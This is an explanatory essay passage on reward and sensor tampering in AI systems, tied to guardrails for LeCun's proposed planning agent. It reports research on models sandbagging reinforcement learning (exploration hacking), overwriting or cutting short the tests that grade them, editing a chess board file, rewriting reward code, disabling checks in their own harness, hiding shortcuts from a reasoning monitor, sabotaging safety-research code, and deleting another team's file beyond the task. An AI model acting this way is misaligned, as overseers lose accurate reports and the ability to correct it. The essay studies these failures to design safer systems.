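Unlike those learners, language models have a concept of training. They also produce much of their own training data, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model could exploit this. The paper defines exploration hacking as strategically changing what one explores during training to influence the result.

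Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, to underperform on certain tasks, then tried to recover its abilities with reinforcement learning. On one set of coding tasks, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases, while the altered model passed about 20% in the situations where it had learned to hold back. In the version with the most fine-tuning, performance in those situations stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning, but a version with less fine-tuning recovered much of its ability.

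On a set of biology questions, the altered model's accuracy fell in the targeted situations and rose elsewhere during training that rewarded accuracy. Fine-tuning made a large difference. On another coding benchmark, a model that the researchers had only instructed to underperform returned to normal within 100 training steps.

The resistance was easy to detect and undo. Other language models monitoring the outputs could reliably distinguish the altered model from weaker models performing at full ability. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good work doesn't depend on the model's own exploration, and it restored accuracy on the biology questions from 80% to 98% in ten steps. Recovery on the coding tasks took about 100 steps.

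Jang and colleagues trained these models to resist, so the experiments show that resistance can work, not that models develop it by themselves. They also tested frontier models that had no such training. Some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training, and they did so more often when they discovered this information in their environment than when the prompt supplied it. These models were limited mainly by a weak tendency to act on such reasoning, rather than by their ability to reason.

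These models had no critic like the one LeCun proposes, so the evidence about his design is indirect. But the success of supervised fine-tuning suggests that training the critic partly on trips the robot did not choose could help in the route example. A technician could send the robot down the aisle on a fixed schedule, or copy in records from other robots. Either would correct the estimate of 5.0. To correct the estimate of 0, at least some of those trips would need a sensor the robot cannot mute.

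## Tampering observed in trained systems

The models that Jang and colleagues studied resisted their training because researchers had taught them to, but other systems have learned to falsify their scores without being taught. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the judgments of people who watched it on video. As Africa and Ting recount, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. This was input tampering, because the video no longer showed whether the hand had grasped anything.

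*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which DeepMind researchers published the same year, includes a test for this kind of failure. An agent has to water tomatoes and gets reward for each tomato that looks watered. If it goes to a square with a bucket, all the tomatoes look watered. Standard learning agents found the bucket without any hint, another case of input tampering.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger and colleagues, 2023) provides text datasets for testing whether a method can pick out the cases where measurements indicate a success that did not happen. The researchers built the tampering into the data, so the datasets don't show how often a trained system would tamper.

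In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Some of the models went on to rewrite the code that computed their reward, which is cost-function tampering. Their training had encouraged cheating in general but never this act. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, reports a rate below 1% and notes that neither retraining the models not to cheat nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior. The main doubt raised in the review is whether models would do this without such an artificial series of tasks.

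Some evidence comes from researchers who were working on something else. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems that surprised their developers, and mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behavior. In one case, a system bypassed human oversight of a physical manipulation task. In another, an agent in a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations to feign success, which closely resembles using a delusion box. The collection shows that such behavior can appear unprompted, but not how often, because nobody counted the systems that behaved as expected.

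### Models that grade their own answers

Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment had two comparison conditions, which make it possible to estimate how much the reward mattered. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. In the main condition, the model's grade for its own answer was its reward. In both comparison conditions, an external measure of quality set the reward, and the model graded itself in only one of them.

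When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward, quality was about 0.20. Llama's grades for its summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Part of the rest may come from the quality measure, ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference summary and can therefore give a decent summary a low score for using different words. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was about 0.20 when the grade counted as reward and close to zero or negative when it didn't.

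The models tampered with an input here, since the reward function calculated the reward from the grade. Nobody told them to inflate the grade, but training rewarded high grades directly, so inflation was to be expected. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while still getting about 75% of the answers right. A system can tamper and still do its task, so a good delivery record would not show that the warehouse robot's guardrail works.

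### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents can tamper unusually easily because the program that scores their work is often stored alongside it. *Steering RL training* rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for solving programming puzzles. The model could also tamper with its cost function by overwriting `run_tests()`, the function that evaluated its solutions. Ordinary reward was enough to teach it to do this, without any prompting to cheat or training on examples of cheating. It learned to do so in every run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and cheated 79% of the time when evaluated afterward.

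In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, researchers first taught a model about possible hacks, through documents or its prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to use the hacks, such as ending the test program early so that the tests appeared to pass. This is input tampering because the result the scorer receives no longer depends on whether the code works. The model also began to misbehave outside those environments, and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

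A model can find such a trick without training on the particular task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which language models had to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. In one method, o3 edited the file that stored the board, which was input tampering if the file was supposed to record the result of legal moves. The models were told only to win, though, and could not do so by honest play, so these rates may be a poor guide to how models behave in games they could win fairly.

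ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), deliberately gives coding agents tests that contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification has to fail some tests, so a perfect score proves that it broke a rule. An agent that writes code to satisfy the wrong tests is gaming them rather than tampering with them, because the tests still run as written and correctly register what the code does.

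Training models on minor cheating can lead them to cheat in more harmful ways. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after fine-tuning on examples of hacking that did little harm, models successfully hacked 78% of tasks where this required serious harm, up from 28%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of successful hacking from 23% to 50% on tasks where it required evading oversight. Without this fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini each successfully hacked more than half of the tasks where this required both serious harm and evading oversight. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the percentages may not apply to real work.

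Reward hacking rates vary widely among the newest models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in December 2026 that runs models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates cover more than tampering, because Gray Swan also counts agents that reach a goal in a way that undermines it or that cross a boundary. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage overstepped its task by deleting a large file that another team was still using, but it did not falsify any measurement.

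It is unclear why some models cheat so much more than others. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studied DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models that cheat more as agents also more often make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. The link could come from a general tendency to bluff or from what each developer cares about. When models misrepresented their work, their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, and a typical model just began to summarize what it had done.

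Tampering can also outlast the task in which it occurs. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and checks. Later versions inherit the changes, so a check that one version disables can stay disabled. A critic can similarly keep the effects of a misleading record, though in a learned prediction rather than in code.

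### A penalty on what a model writes

Google accidentally produced a clear case of input tampering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

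The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but it was computed from text the model wrote, so the model could lower it by not mentioning them, much as an agent could satisfy a camera-based guardrail by turning the camera. The developers did not intend to train the model to do this, and the model may not have planned it. Training could simply have strengthened reasoning that happened not to mention a shortcut.

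Gemini 4 Argon itself did better. It did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google had built to elicit such behavior, but in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading.

### From language models to planners

Most of these systems are language models with no fixed cost function over encoded sensor data, so only some of the evidence applies to LeCun's agent. The most relevant finding is that optimization can discover a way to falsify a score without hints from the designers. Qwen3-4B needed training to learn the `run_tests()` trick, but LeCun's planner could tamper as soon as its world model predicted that doing so would lower its cost, before developers had seen any milder version of the behavior.

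Gray Swan's low rates suggest that developers can make cheating rare in a language model, but this evidence applies less well to LeCun's planner. To make cheating rare there, they would have to change the cost, the cost's inputs, or the actions and plans available to the planner.

On the other hand, language models have advantages that a robot would lack. Their training data describes tests, graders and reward functions, and they can often change a score by editing one file. A robot would have to learn from its own sensor data what happens when its camera turns. A high rate of cheating in code therefore can't be used to estimate how often a robot would tamper with its sensors. The newsletter post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* mentions that Anthropic built a reward-seeking version of Claude for research. Such a model would have an aim similar to a planner's, but would still choose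 its actions differently.

There is much less evidence from robots and learned world models. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) presents four cases of reward hacking in systems that score generated videos of robots at work, but generating a video is a different task from controlling a robot. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a remedy for reward hacking. A simulated robot without the remedy did worse on the true measure when a sensor fault added reward for hard impacts. None of these experiments let a planner with a learned world model turn its own camera away.

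### A rug over the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated the cleaning robot that hides messes from itself. The robot moves around a board of 25 squares, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so it counts a dirty square covered by a rug as clean. The true score counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

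Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered the dirt and got a sensor score of 24.0 and a true score of 0. The other always used the bin and got a sensor score of 23.9 and a true score of 3.6. The final sensor scores were almost equal, but covering dirt takes one action, while delivering it to the bin takes a whole trip.

Osei then trained an agent for 500 episodes on the sensor score, with additional guidance toward the dirt and the bin. The final policy had a sensor score of 23 and a true score of 0. The robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Since the sensor score starts at 20, a third patch must also have stopped looking dirty, presumably because the robot picked it up and kept it. (This does not match the paper's separate tally, which shows an increase of only two.) Covering dirt is input tampering, but keeping it is gaming, because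 the sensor correctly registers a clean floor.

The agent found both tricks unprompted, though Osei had designed the board to make them possible and trained it on a single layout. The agent's own input, unlike the sensor, distinguished covered dirt from clean floor, so the agent still had accurate information about the mess when it tampered. A cost computed from that input could have penalized using the rug.

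### Agents that can reset their own needs

The closest test of a hardwired intrinsic cost comes from Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The agent has three needs, which grow over time and which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need h is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. A fixed function combines them into a drive,

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

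and the agent's intrinsic reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Added up over an episode, this reward equals the starting drive minus the final drive. It can therefore never exceed 0.75, however the agent behaves.

Designers might hope that such a limit makes the reward safe, because it caps what an agent can gain by exploiting it. Metoyer tested this by adding an action that sets all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, since it changes the drive function's inputs but not the function itself. The agents learned by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that does not plan with a world model. They also got a reward for completing the task, which in the main environment was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

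With the reset action, 2 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. One group of runs in the main environment also shows the effect of charging the agent for each reset:

| Reward and available actions | Agents that learned the task, of 20 | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 | – |
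| With intrinsic reward, no reset | 20 | – |
| With intrinsic reward, free reset | 1 | 6.1% |
| Reset costs 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| Reset costs 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Reset costs 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

The intrinsic reward helped when the agent had to earn it, but when the agent could reset its needs without penalty, it did worse than with no intrinsic reward. A modest penalty for resetting fixed the problem, but Metoyer knew which action to penalize because he had added it himself.

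These agents gave up the task even though doing so lowered their score. An agent that never completes the task can score at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the main environment and found that an agent could score at least 1.46 on every one by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents scored only about 0.7.

They also chose among their seven actions almost at random, using the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% by chance. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of episodes. Metoyer concludes that it is safer to say PPO failed to learn the task than to say it learned to tamper. A likely reason is that intrinsic rewards for the key and then the door normally guide the agent, but once a reset has relieved its needs, these rewards are small and it has less to learn from.

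Some agents without a reset action developed a similarly unprofitable habit. When their needs grew quickly, most agents in the main environment repeatedly picked up and dropped the key to relieve the same need. This gaming earned them less than completing the task would have. In the second environment, agents did this early in training, but almost all of them stopped.

A planner with an accurate world model would probably avoid both failures by resetting its needs when that helped and then going through the door. Resetting the needs hurts nobody in Metoyer's environment. But if one of the needs stood for keeping away from people, the planner would reset it and complete its task, and its success rate would look excellent. The limit of 0.75 would not apply to LeCun's agent either. His planner adds up the cost of every predicted state, so a false low reading reduces the total by more as the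 plan gets longer.

Metoyer next used search to find a reward instead of designing one by hand. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a search algorithm scored 120 combinations of drives by how well agents learned with each. The selected reward helped agents on both tasks used in the search and on one that was not. When Metoyer added a free reset, the number of agents that learned the key-and-door task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The agents' average success rate over all of training fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% achieved by agents with only the task reward.

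Metoyer had publicly predicted a collapse before running the test. The search could not favor a reward that would withstand a reset, because no agent in the search could perform one. Developers would face the same problem if they chose a guardrail because it worked well in a simulator with a fixed camera, then put it on a robot that can turn its head.

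## Costs defined on beliefs about the world

The simulated robot that hid dirt under a rug still had accurate information about the dirt, but its score came from a sensor that could not detect dirt under the rug. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a general remedy in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility (the quantity it maximizes) from the state of that model.

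Hibbard illustrates the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He therefore judges that they are reasonably happy, and he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they are. He can still watch a movie, because what he sees in it updates his model of make-believe worlds and doesn't change his model of the real one.

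### Utility over hidden states

Hibbard's agent looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It picks the q with the highest value of P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length, so it favors short programs that make the history likely. Such a program has internal states that the agent may never observe directly. Let z be one possible history of those states. The utility of h is

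u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over every z, and u_q(h, z) is the utility if the hidden states were z. The agent thus averages over everything that might be true, weighted by its probability. If the utility depends on a single yes-or-no fact, the sum has only two terms. For a guardrail that costs 10 when a person is in the aisle and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is 10p, where p is the probability that someone is there.

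One of his two worked examples has a hidden variable s that is either true or false. The world sets s at random every fourth step and leaves it unchanged in between. The agent gets a utility of 1 if its previous action matches s, and 0 otherwise. It can normally see s, but it can also overwrite its own observation, which is a simple version of the delusion box. When it overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops, the earlier value comes back, so the agent can discover that s is stored somewhere other than in the observation.

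An agent that watches s can predict it in three steps out of four and has to guess in the fourth, so its average utility is ¾ · 1 + ¼ · ½ = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations permanently, it loses track of s and its average falls to 0.5. An agent that got utility for matching the observation instead of s would overwrite the observation with whatever matched its last action and score 1 every time.

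The example leaves open the possibility that the agent will sometimes use the box. The agent needs only one observation in every four steps, at the moment s may change, so it could overwrite the other three without losing anything, though it would gain nothing either. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model places no further value on observing. In his other example, the agent must infer a variable it never sees from two others. That world departs from its usual pattern in 1% of steps, which is enough to make continued observation worthwhile. He acknowledges that two examples are not a proof about agents in general.

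### The camera plan with a belief-based cost

Suppose the warehouse robot's guardrail cost is 10 times the probability that a person is in the aisle when it drives through. An ideal reasoner could not lower this cost by turning the camera, because a view of the wall is no evidence about the aisle and should not change the robot's belief. Even when an observation is informative, the beliefs the robot might end up with average out to its current belief, so it can't expect to make the aisle seem safer by choosing what to look at. Turning the camera to the wall before driving past the person would leave the guardrail cost the same and add a separate cost of 1 for the effort of turning.

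A real robot may partly forget what it can't see. If it still believes with probability p that the person is there after the camera turns, the camera plan costs 10p + 1. Waiting costs 4, so the robot waits whenever p is greater than 0.3. For example, the camera plan costs 10 when p is 0.9, so the robot waits, but 3 when p is 0.2, so it turns the camera and drives. An encoder without memory gives p = 0, which brings the cost back to 1 and removes the protection.

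Raising the penalty now helps, as it does with a trick that might fail. With a guardrail cost of 1,000 instead of 10, a remaining belief p of just over 0.3% is enough to make the robot wait. No penalty helps if p is exactly 0.

The robot's model must also include the robot's own actions. Otherwise the robot might take the absence of a person from the picture as evidence that the aisle is empty. Hibbard makes this point about his examples, where the agent can allow for its blocked view only because its utility depends on its actions as well as its observations.

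The cost should also rise in proportion to the probability. Suppose the robot comes to a corner and thinks there is a 40% chance that someone is behind it. It can look around the corner at no cost, and if it sees someone, it can wait at a cost of 4. With the proportional guardrail, driving on without looking costs 0.4 · 10 = 4, and looking first has an expected cost of 0.4 · 4 = 1.6, so the robot looks. If the guardrail instead cost 10 when the probability exceeded one half and 0 otherwise, driving on without looking would cost nothing, while looking first would still have an expected cost of 1.6, so the robot would drive on without looking.

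This could matter for LeCun's phrase "subject to safety guardrails". A robot is rarely certain that an aisle is empty, so an absolute constraint on its beliefs needs a probability cutoff, and the robot may have a reason to avoid information that would raise its estimate above that cutoff. A very low cutoff would avoid the problem in this example. If the designers forbade driving whenever the probability that the aisle was occupied exceeded 1%, the robot would have to look before it could move.

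### Conditions for history-based and belief-based costs

Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard demonstrated his method only in specific cases. They state more general conditions in three claims, phrased in terms of rewards.

A cost function can take the agent's whole history of observations and actions as input. According to Claim 7, such a function can avoid the input tampering problem if a deterministic policy, a rule that fixes one action for each history, reliably does the task. The history shows whether the agent has followed that policy, so the function can give a low cost only while it does. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the function would reward the agent only if it took one step up, then stepped right, then stopped. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is impractical, because anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the policy itself.

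A less extreme version might be useful in the warehouse. The guardrail could penalize the robot for entering any stretch of floor that its camera has not shown to be clear within the last second. The penalty would then apply even if the camera were turned away, a crate blocked the lens, or the floor were in a blind spot. It would not apply if the robot hung a photograph of an empty aisle in front of the camera, unless the function also detected from the robot's actions that it had just done so.

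The other two claims are about costs computed from the agent's belief state, which summarizes what the agent needs from its history to make predictions. Both assume that the cost function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The claims differ in how the agent regards future changes to its model. Suppose a software update would make the robot forget people as soon as they leave the picture.

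According to Claim 8, a belief-based agent that takes such changes into account may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The robot foresees that after the update it would drive into people it had forgotten, and its present model gives those futures a high cost, so it has a reason to block the update. It may also have a reason to block a good update if the fixed cost function would misinterpret the way the new model represents beliefs.

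By Claim 9, an agent that plans as if its current model will keep choosing its actions has no instrumental goal to influence the model, so it would neither seek nor resist the update. LeCun's planner seems closer to this kind of agent, because it uses its current world model for every step of a plan and does not predict how training will change that model.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent would solve the input tampering problem, but only if the cost function accurately scores belief states by whether the agent has done its task. Otherwise the agent could lower its costs without doing the task, by getting into belief states that the function scores incorrectly. The observations must also sometimes reveal the truth, because a belief state only summarizes the history and can't contain a fact that nothing in the history indicates.

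The gridworld meets the condition on observations. The agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by adding a fifth fake diamond, so keeping track of the real diamond helps it predict what it will see later. Designers can also reward the agent only when it is clear that the task is complete, which makes the agent responsible for providing evidence. Similarly, a guardrail could treat the aisle as occupied until the robot has good evidence that it is empty.

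### Whether LeCun's costs already qualify

LeCun's cost functions take encoded states as input, so they are arguably already belief-based. This depends on whether those states keep track of things the sensors no longer detect. LeCun gives his agent a short-term memory that the world model can use for this. He says the fast policy may also use the memory to get more complete information about earlier states, but he doesn't say this about the intrinsic cost.

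Later in the paper, LeCun suggests keeping the state of the world in a writable memory with an entry for each object or place, which is closer to what a guardrail needs. When someone moves a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the agent updates the entries for the bottle and the two rooms and leaves the rest unchanged. If the robot had an entry for the person in the aisle, turning the camera would give it no reason to change that entry.

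| What the guardrail receives | Belief that the person is there after the camera turns | Cost of the camera plan | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encoding of the latest image | 0 | 1 | Turns the camera and drives |
| A state that fades quickly | 0.2 | 3 | Turns the camera and drives |
| A memory entry that persists | 1 | 11 | Waits |

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel measure cost against a single goal image, not against beliefs about the world. That image can't show, for example, who was in the room before the camera turned.

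A belief-based cost also needs a way to represent uncertainty. In LeCun's design, latent variables stand for what the agent cannot predict, and the planner samples different values to get different futures. If the person is still in the aisle in 90% of the samples, averaging the guardrail cost over them gives 9, as Hibbard's equation would. LeCun also allows the planner to take the variance of the cost into account. In games and other adversarial situations, he wants the search to consider the latent values that make the cost highest. Under this rule, the guardrail cost would be the full 10 if even one sampled future had a person in the aisle, so the robot might never go around a blind corner. It would be dangerous for the search to choose latent values that lower the cost, as it does with actions, because the robot would then plan as if the person had left.

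LeCun's design therefore allows belief-based costs but does not guarantee them. He includes object permanence in a chart of what infants learn, and wants machines to learn such basic knowledge of the world by observation. An agent that learned object permanence might well remember the person, but its designers would still have to make sure the guardrail received that memory.

### A fixed cost function and a changing encoder

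Even if the guardrail works on the day the robot is installed, it could fail later if the encoder keeps learning, because the fixed cost function can't adapt to changes in the encoder.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two predictive models that both assign 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2. One represents this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means that a person is in the aisle, and the guardrail cost is 10 times the first number. With the first model, driving ahead costs 9, so the robot waits. If training then replaces the first model with the second, driving ahead costs 1, even though nothing in the warehouse has changed and nobody has tampered with anything. The robot now drives ahead when its model gives a 90% probability that a person is in the aisle. It also waits when the aisle is 90% likely to be empty, because the second model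 represents that belief as (0.9, 0.1).

A real encoder would probably not simply swap two numbers, but it might shift hundreds of them slightly, making the guardrail less accurate without causing an obvious failure. In LeCun's design, the representation can also change between tasks, even without further training, because the configurator adjusts the perception module to extract what each task requires. For carrying crates, that might be shelves and crates, but the guardrail needs perception to detect people during every task.

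The designers could let the encoder keep learning and use a frozen copy of the old one only for the guardrail. The world model would then have to predict future states in both the old and new encodings, and the guardrail would still be subject to the old encoder's mistakes. Alternatively, they could retrain the cost function whenever the encoder changed. That would give up the immutability that LeCun wants, and an agent might be able to influence the new training data.

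In Hibbard's proposal, the designers describe what they care about in terms that don't depend on the agent's internal code. They might define utility as 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and identify him by his address, a physical description and some photographs. The agent finds the part of its learned model that fits the description, and may have to match it again as the model changes. Hibbard assumes suitable matching algorithms exist and leaves out the details. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. A wrong match seems more dangerous, since the agent would pursue the wrong thing with no sign of an error.

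### What a predictor has reason to remember

The other difficulty is that the world model learns by predicting encoded sensor data. Everitt and colleagues warn that when a model is trained to predict observations, representing progress on the task helps its predictions only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

In ordinary work, the robot often looks away from a person and then looks back. Remembering the person helps it predict the second view, so training can teach it to remember. A person who stays behind the robot for the whole trip never affects a later view, and neither does a person in front of a camera that the robot has permanently covered, so training does not directly teach the model to keep track of them. A model that learned to remember people it briefly looked away from might still keep track of people in these cases, but the designers would be relying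 on it to generalize.

Hibbard acknowledged in 2013 that his approach requires an accurate model, but thought that agents without one would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is true of gross errors, but a robot with an excellent model for finding crates and avoiding shelves could still lose track of people behind it, and nobody would notice the problem until someone was hurt.

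Even a model that keeps track of the person may store that information in a form the cost function can't use. It might be spread over thousands of numbers, none of which represents the person on its own. The designers need a function that extracts the information from the model, and they have to train it on examples they can label. If they label camera images, the function may learn to predict what the camera will show instead of extracting that information.

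### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search finds the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

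To predict what the tampered camera will show, the predictor has to use information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and consider whether it will also answer honestly about harder situations.

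Two very different reporters would give the right answers in training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person only thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond among the points and gives the matching answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video, and gives that answer.

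Both have the same training error if the people who provide the answers are always right. If those people make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower error because it copies their mistakes. For a plan that would fool a person, the human simulator outputs that the diamond is safe.

A guardrail could query such a reporter about whether anyone is in the robot's path. A direct translator would make the guardrail belief-based in the sense Hibbard intended. A human simulator would bring back the original problem in a milder form. People can easily see that a camera is pointing at a wall, so they could label it as dangerous, but they could not correctly label the photograph of an empty aisle if it was good enough to fool them too.

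Designers could also add more cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against sophisticated plans and because it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They look for training methods that would work even in the worst case. In their approach, one side proposes a method and the other describes a situation in which it fails.

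The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an entry that uses pairs of worlds with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides its theft. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the entry proposes rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to what really happens. But a sensitive reporter may still be inaccurate, since its answers could vary with a hidden detail unrelated to the diamond. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the center's later attempt to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to, by checking whether the model reaches a familiar prediction in an unfamiliar way.

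### A proof about feedback

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. The problem remains unsolved, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since given it an exact form, using the causal influence diagrams that Everitt, one of the coauthors, had earlier applied to tampering. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when

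P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible answer y′. A truthful answer is one that is actually correct. An honest agent can be wrong, but Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a promising way to train honesty.

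Two further theorems show how this can fail. In the first, the evaluator who checks the answers makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the agent can learn. Every "robustly capable" agent then predicts the evaluator's judgment instead of answering honestly. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method selects agents only by their training performance, it may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator.

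Suppose warehouse staff label recordings for the guardrail, and they regularly miss people crouching behind pallets. The first theorem implies that an ideal learner will miss them too, even if its own model contains them. If the staff never miss anyone in the training recordings but would be fooled by a photograph, the second theorem implies that the guardrail might be fooled too.

The results are narrower than the word "impossibility" in the title may suggest. A robustly capable agent behaves optimally under every change to its environment, which no real network does. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't apply to methods that favor one kind of agent over another, for example by examining an agent's internal computations. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods in this way but offer no solution. They also assume that the agent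 and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out a large part of the problem for a robot whose encoder has learned its own variables.

### Experiments with language models

Most recent experiments have used language models that contain information they don't report. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes two of the earlier ones. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word, while denying that they knew it, and compared methods for extracting it.

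Other researchers have studied concealment that they didn't have to create. Because of their training, Qwen3 models withhold facts they have learned about politically sensitive topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that three methods worked best for eliciting these facts: writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, showing it examples of the desired kind of answer, and fine-tuning it to be honest. The best methods also worked on larger open-weight models. For detecting lies, asking a language model to classify the answers came close to the best possible result, and classifiers that used internal activations did about as well with less computation.

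Getting a model to reveal what it knows is harder when developers have trained it to resist. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) built a model that withholds what it knows about vulnerabilities in code, and trained it to resist prompts and further training meant to extract that knowledge. The model resisted every elicitation method the researchers tried, although its written reasoning contained evidence of the solutions it withheld. The researchers don't claim it would resist every possible method.

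*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the problem of the fallible evaluator more directly. Its method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells the model how good the oversight is in each case. After training, developers ask the model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The varied training could teach the model how answers should change as the evaluator improves. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, so the method still depends on the model extrapolating correctly.

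These experiments are encouraging about one part of the problem because they show that models often contain usable knowledge that their answers leave out. They are less informative about LeCun's agent. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts are likely to resemble ours, and the researchers already knew the facts they were trying to extract. A robot's encoder learns from sensor data and has no such connection to human concepts. Its designers must work out which of its numbers represent the person, and confirm that those numbers track the person rather than a picture. This is a different problem from extracting knowledge that a model conceals.

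The warehouse has one advantage over the vault because the designers can often arrange to know the truth during training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had only inferred until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Ceiling cameras in a test warehouse could similarly let the designers observe where people are. They could have people stand behind the robot, in its blind spot, and behind photographs of empty aisles, and train the guardrail's reader to report their positions as shown by the ceiling cameras. A reader that only predicted what the robot's own camera shows would do badly on these examples.

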